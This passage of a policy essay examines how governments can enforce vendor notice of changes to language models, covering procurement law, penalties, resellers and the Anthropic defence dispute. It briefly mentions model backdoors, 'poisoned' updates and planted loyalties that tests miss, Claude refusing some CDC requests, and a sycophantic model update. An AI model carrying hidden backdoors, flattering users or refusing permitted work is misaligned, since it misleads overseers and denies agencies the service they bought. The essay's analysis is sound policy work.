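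Britain now has its own test, in the Procurement Act 2023. A modification is substantial if it changes the contract's length by more than 10%, materially changes its scope, or materially shifts the economic balance towards the supplier. Who else might have bid is no longer part of the definition, but it still matters for older contracts. The Act covers only procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025, as the UK Government explains in its policy note.

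The British Act also lets a buyer deal with a "known risk" that it identified in the tender, and a model's retirement is an obvious one to list. But the supplier must not have caused the risk to materialise. A reseller could rely on this provision when a developer withdraws a model. A developer that sells directly to the government and retires its own model probably couldn't, so its contract needs an express term on replacements.

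A British authority must publish a contract change notice before it makes many larger changes to a contract. If it learns of a model switch from a changelog on the day, it can't publish the notice beforehand or take legal advice on whether the replacement needs a new tender. *New Contract Management Playbook published by the Cabinet Office*, by the law firm DWF, reports that the government now encourages contract managers to contribute what they have learned to the design of later contracts. A manager who has been through one model retirement could tell the next purchasing team how many weeks the tests and legal advice took, so that the team could set a suitable notice period.

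## Whether a notice duty can be enforced

By early December 2026, no public report described a government penalising a vendor for failing to disclose a change to a language model. This doesn't show that the duty fails, because the GSA clause had been in force for less than seven weeks and few older contracts required such notices. But a vendor that misses a notice has many ways to avoid a penalty, and the penalty can be tiny.

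Suppose the benefits agency is a US federal agency that buys its chatbot from a reseller for $2 million a year, under an order that contains the GSA clause. An edit to the system prompt makes the chatbot leave out hardship exceptions, and nobody tells the agency.

### Proving a breach

The agency has to show that the service changed, that the change materially increased bias or made the answers worse, and that the contractor identified the problem more than seven days ago. If the agency ends the contract for default, it also has the burden of justifying that decision. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most federal contract disputes, established this in *Lisbon Contractors* (1987).

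The agency can't tell from its own tests who caused a change in the model's behaviour, and the contractor may blame an edit to the agency's rulebook. The contractor and the developer have the best evidence, which is the prompt's edit history, records of which weights answered each request, and internal test results. Unless the contract requires the contractor to keep these records and hand them over, the agency might see them only in litigation, after the developer has deleted some.

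It may be harder to prove when the contractor identified the problem than to prove the change itself, unless the agency has complained in writing. The contractor can't claim complete ignorance after the date of that complaint.

The phrase "reasonable efforts" makes claims about a model's factual accuracy harder to win. The agency would have to show both that the answers were wrong and that the contractor did less than a sensible company would have done. Lawyers could argue either side of whether OpenAI's efforts were reasonable in its sycophantic update of April 2025, which did well in user tests but made some testers uneasy. According to Will, contractors must also report a harmful change within seven days, and that duty is not limited to reasonable efforts.

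It is therefore easier to prove that a vendor failed to report a known fault than that it failed to prevent the fault. An agency could strengthen both claims by stating a required level of accuracy in the order.

### Cure, suspension and termination

A vendor usually gets a chance to fix a breach before it loses the contract. President Trump's 2025 order on AI purchases calls for a reasonable period to cure before the vendor has to pay for a system's removal. Crowell & Moring noted that the June 2026 draft of the GSA clause required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. Vought likewise links termination to a vendor's refusal to take corrective action.

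This arrangement suits faults the vendor can repair, but it does little about late notice. If the reseller's bad prompt runs from 1 March to 31 May, the chatbot gives about 60,000 answers. The reseller can then delete the line in a minute and say it has cured the breach, but the agency still has to find the applicants who received incomplete advice.

An agreed payment for each late notice would remain due after the repair. US law allows such payments, called liquidated damages, if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the loss and not a punishment. The sum could be based on the cost of retesting. Grading 680 new answers at two minutes each takes about 23 hours, which costs $1,360 at $60 an hour. The agency could add the cost of contacting affected applicants. A sum of this size wouldn't deter a large developer, but it would not depend on the price of the order.

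Many faults never lead to a formal cure notice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Nothing in the court record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

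An agency that can't wait for a repair can stop using the model. The October clause lets the government suspend use "at any time", as Will reports, so the agency doesn't have to prove anything first. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. Suspension stops the income of a vendor that charges by the token, so it puts more pressure on that vendor than on one that has already collected a flat fee. The agency needs a fallback, such as a staffed telephone line, or most of the harm will fall on applicants.

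The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, without alleging fault, if it pays for the work done and some of the contractor's costs of winding down. Because leaving is easy, an agency has less reason to prove a breach. Proving one would let the agency charge the contractor for removing the system, but GSA has capped that charge.

### What 25% of an order is worth

Decommissioning costs are what an agency spends to remove a system, for example by moving data, rebuilding connections to other software and retraining staff. Pullin and colleagues report that in June, GSA wanted its contracting officer to set a cap as a percentage of the contract's value. Will reports that the October clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order, which can be much smaller than the whole contract.

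On the benefits agency's $2 million order, the most it could recover is $500,000. If removing the chatbot costs $60,000, the cap has no effect. In 2025, however, several companies offered models to federal agencies at nominal prices:

| Order | Price | Most the contractor pays towards removal |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency's chatbot | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| A small departmental order | $40,000 | $10,000 |
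| ChatGPT or Claude, August 2025 offers | $1 | 25 cents |
| Gemini, August 2025 offer | 47 cents | About 12 cents |
| Grok, September 2025 offer | 42 cents | About 10 cents |

If the agency had bought its chatbot for $1 and removal cost $60,000, the agency would have to pay $59,999.75 itself. The $1 offers predate the clause, so the cap applies only if a contracting officer has added the clause or the agency has placed a new order that contains it.

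The offers also changed in 2026, when OpenAI moved from a flat fee to a discount on tokens. A busy agency's orders could therefore become much larger, and the cap would rise with them. Google's price was due to last through 2026, and xAI's runs until March 2027. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform on 27 February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department. With token pricing, an agency should also settle whether the 25% applies to the order's ceiling or to the amount spent. If an order has a ceiling of $100,000 and the agency has spent $8,000, the cap could be $25,000 or $2,000. Including a minimum dollar figure would solve both problems.

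The cap covers only decommissioning costs. The agency might also claim a price reduction or the extra cost of a replacement. But the standard federal terms for commercial products generally exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a defect. A family that missed a hardship payment because of the chatbot isn't a party to the contract, and the agency can't easily recover the money on its behalf.

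A large developer has more to fear from losing future business. Officials record contractors' performance in a shared federal database, which other agencies consult before awarding work. In serious cases the government can debar a company from new federal contracts, often for up to three years. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists suspension and debarment among the risks for vendors that fail material requirements. But officials may hesitate to debar a company whose model thousands of their colleagues use every day.

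### When an unreported change becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act carries the largest financial penalties. The government can recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment, plus a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 per claim at 2025 rates. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a developer's engineer could start a case about a change that the agency never noticed.

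In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be false if it makes specific statements about what the company supplied and leaves out a breach that makes those statements misleading. The case concerned a mental health clinic that billed for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications. An invoice for "AI services, May" contains few specific statements. The government has a much better case if the invoice lists a tested version of a model when a different one was running. An agency could require the contractor to list the model versions and prompt dates in use on every invoice, and to confirm there that it has reported all required changes.

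The breach must also be material, meaning it would tend to influence the decision to pay. This differs from the GSA clause's "material change", which concerns the effect on the model. A change could make answers noticeably worse even though the agency would still have paid the invoice.

Vought tells agencies to identify relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". That label helps the government, but in *Escobar* the Supreme Court said that it does not settle whether a requirement is material. The government's response to a known breach counts for more, and continuing to pay in full is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that receives three late notices, files them and pays every invoice may have weakened its case about the fourth. It should answer each late notice in writing and, where the fault is serious, withhold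 part of the payment.

Another gap in Vought's instruction is that it applies only to the documents agencies request when they buy a model. If the contract doesn't require updated disclosures, there is no later notice for the label to apply to.

Under the False Claims Act, the government must then prove that the company acted with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned the prices that pharmacies reported to government health programmes. The Supreme Court held that a company that thought its claims were false can't escape liability just because its lawyers later find a reasonable reading of the rules under which the claims were true.

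What the company's staff knew or believed could decide a case about a prompt edit. If a manager writes, "This will obviously skew the welfare answers, but let's not tell the agency," that message is still evidence of knowledge even if the company later disputes the meaning of "bias." If the staff sincerely believed that the edit made the answers fairer, the government would probably lose. A company that avoids testing so it won't learn of a problem is taking a risk, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

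Suppose the bad prompt ran for six months of the $2 million order, and the agency paid $1 million in six invoices over that time. If a court in a false claims case decided that the service was worth 10% less than the agency paid, the loss would be $100,000, trebled to $300,000 in damages. Penalties on the six invoices would add about $86,000 to $172,000. On a $1 order with a single invoice, the damages would be negligible but the penalty could still exceed $14,000, so a false claims case is one of the few remedies that a nominal price doesn't eliminate.

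The Justice Department has already used this law against MORSECORP, a defence contractor that failed to correct outdated information. The company had given the Pentagon a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for its cybersecurity. In 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The case involved other security failures too, but it is still encouraging for a notice duty because the company had supplied a number, learned that it was wrong and left it in place. A notice duty could similarly require vendors to supply a score on agreed test questions and correct it when it changes.

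### When the vendor is a reseller

The agency's contract binds the reseller, not the developer. If the developer edits its prompt without announcing it and the reseller's tests miss the effect, the reseller has probably not broken the seven-day rule, because it hasn't identified a harmful change, even though the developer may have known about the effect from the start.

Ramsden and Loring (2026), who advise contractors, warn in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* that contractors under the June draft are "bearing compliance risk they do not fully control". Developers sell on standard terms, which a small reseller may be unable to change. The October clause passes fewer duties down the supply chain, but a reseller still relies on the developer to learn about changes.

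The reseller also bears a disproportionate share of the financial risk. Suppose it pays the developer $1.6 million of the agency's $2 million and keeps $400,000. If the agency terminates for cause and removal costs $500,000 or more, the reseller can owe $500,000, which is $100,000 more than its margin. It might try to recover the money from the developer, but commercial software terms often limit such claims. A sensible reseller would either raise its price or avoid promising anything about the model's behaviour.

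A short side agreement in which the developer promises to notify the agency directly would work better than reducing the reseller's liability, which would lower prices but leave the agency with nobody to hold responsible. The reseller would answer for its own prompt, filters and choice of model, and the developer for its weights and instructions. Developers that want federal sales could offer one standard agreement to all their resellers, and GSA could negotiate it once for every agency.

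The False Claims Act can also apply to a developer that has no government contract, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. A developer that lied to a reseller about a change could be liable, but one that said nothing would be harder to pursue unless it had promised the reseller it would give notice.

### Who negotiates and who monitors

A remedy also depends on someone at the agency reading the notice and acting on it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that purchasing rules written long before modern AI still determined which systems cities examined and who made the decisions. Cities mostly checked systems bought through formal competitions, but AI also arrived through small purchases, free products and new features in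 software they already used. In those cases, the city may have no chance to negotiate a notice clause.

City staff also had trouble getting information and better terms from vendors. A city with a few hundred licences is a minor customer for a national software company, which would lose little revenue if the city left. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. Cities that employ people to oversee AI purchases are probably better prepared than most, which makes the findings more worrying for small towns.

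After a contract is signed, responsibility for it usually passes from purchasing staff to the department that uses the software. The chatbot's strange answers may then be seen only by caseworkers who have never read the notice clause, and not by the lawyer who negotiated it. If nobody is assigned to check such answers against the clause, a vendor that failed to give notice can go unpunished even when the legal case against it is strong.

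Federal agencies have more money and lawyers, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found weaknesses in them too. In December 2023, it reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories of their AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate entries. An agency that doesn't know which of its products contain a model can't tell whether a notice affects it. In July 2025, GAO reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and that officials said they had too few technical staff and too little money. In January 2026, it recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

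Evidence from cloud services suggests that even well-staffed agencies leave remedies out of their contracts. In 2016 GAO checked 21 federal cloud contracts against ten recommended practices, including specifying enforceable consequences for poor performance. Seven contracts met all ten. Federal purchasing has changed since then, but a notice duty without a stated consequence would repeat that mistake.

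GSA could take over much of this work by negotiating common terms, receiving notices and passing them to every agency that uses the model. It would also have more bargaining power than any single civilian agency. Cities could get some of the same advantage by buying jointly or through a state contract.

### The Anthropic dispute as a test of bargaining power

In 2026 the US defence department took a much stronger measure than termination against Anthropic, which had refused its terms. The dispute was about how the department could use Claude, but the department also said it feared that Anthropic might change a model. Nobody accused Anthropic of hiding such a change.

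The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

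Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to use in autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that the government decides which lawful operations to conduct and that no supplier should have a veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A democratic government has a serious argument for keeping military decisions with officials who answer to voters, and so does a company for refusing to sell a product for work it considers the product unfit to do.

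On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the new term, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

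Anthropic gave evidence that models already running on the department's systems are static, and that it can neither reach them nor see what officials ask. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The government did not rebut this evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

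Two courts then reached opposite results under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case. Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague decided the Washington case, over a dissent by Judge Karen Henderson. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Washington case in detail.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
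|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other covert subversion | Also manipulation of a product, even with good motives |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | No retaliation; Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term |
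| Notice to Anthropic | Too little before the government acted | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found it implausible that a company that had openly stated its limits would turn to sabotage. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. She also found no sign that the department had considered less drastic measures, and no explanation of why its own testing would miss hidden biases.

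Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with good intentions but held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the evidence about static models by pointing out that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation.

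Both judges are partly right about the technology. Anthropic's evidence shows that it could not switch off a deployed model during an operation, but does not rule out unwanted changes in the next version. Tests before deployment would catch many changes, though experiments that planted loyalties in models show that tests can miss a narrow one. As Lin observed, all the large developers share this weakness, so it does little to explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The department answered that it no longer trusted the company.

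A duty to disclose changes, with time to test each new version, would have addressed part of the stated fear and been far less burdensome than exclusion. Katsas did not require the department to try it. He held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into each use of Claude.

Henderson read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could also discourage vendors from giving frank notice of a change in values. If the ability to alter a model can count as a security risk whatever the motive, vendors may worry that their notices will end up in a memorandum against them. An agency could reduce this worry by promising in the contract not to treat a timely notice as evidence of bad faith.

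On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts. Lin's ruling bars several other agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but it doesn't stop any agency from ending a contract by lawful means.

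The dispute shows that the largest federal buyer can put heavy pressure on a vendor. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A vendor asked only to report changes would have much less reason to resist than Anthropic did, because reporting doesn't require it to compromise its principles on how people use its product.

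But the government's power was limited because it wanted the product. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. After the break he still wanted up to six more months of service, and in April senior officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Even this pressure did not make Anthropic accept the term. A benefits agency or a city cannot make such threats, so it will depend much more on competition between vendors and on standard clauses that many buyers share.

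### The compelled-speech objection

In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. Vendors could make the same two arguments against a duty to report changes in a model's values.

The First Amendment generally protects companies from being made to express the government's opinions, but courts let the government require some factual disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, provided that the requirement wasn't unduly burdensome. The date on which a vendor replaced a model fits that description well, but a statement that the new model is more biased doesn't, because people disagree about what bias is.

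In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought these reports would reveal the companies' views on controversial subjects. A law that made every developer report how it had shifted its model's political opinions could meet the same objection.

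A purchase contract is easier to defend, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. The Supreme Court limited this argument in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which held that the government may set conditions for a programme it funds but can't use the money to make a recipient profess a belief outside that programme. Requiring notice about a chatbot the agency has bought is well within that limit, but requiring the developer to publicly renounce certain political ideas would exceed it.

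The current GSA clause is more open to the objection than it needs to be, because a vendor that gives notice must in effect admit that a change materially increased bias. If the clause instead required notice of any change to the weights, or to instructions on contested subjects, the vendor would only have to report facts.

Some critics might worry more about what officials do with the notices. An administration that regularly sees how a company adjusts its model's political answers could press for answers it prefers. The Supreme Court's ruling in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) gives some protection, because it held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Contracts could add to this by limiting notices to the products the government uses and requiring copies to be sent to an independent auditor, who would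 see if officials began to ask for political favours.

### The trade-secret objection

A developer can reasonably fear that a notice will reveal a valuable training method or the details of a filter, but an agency can receive information without publishing it. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face criminal charges, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected much of a pesticide maker's claim for compensation because the company had submitted data knowing how the government could use it. A vendor that signs a contract with a clear notice clause is in a similar position. It would have a stronger complaint if the government promised confidentiality and then published the notice.

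If the notices are confidential, an applicant who received a bad answer in April may never learn that the vendor changed the prompt in March, and outside researchers can't check whether the agency responded sensibly. The agency could publish the date of each change, the product affected and a short description, and keep the technical details private.

Governments also lose confidential files, so a leak is still possible. For the most sensitive material, such as the exact rules of a filter that blocks weapons advice, an auditor could inspect the text on the vendor's premises and give the agency only a written finding. Less sensitive material, such as an instruction about how to discuss welfare spending, hardly needs this precaution.
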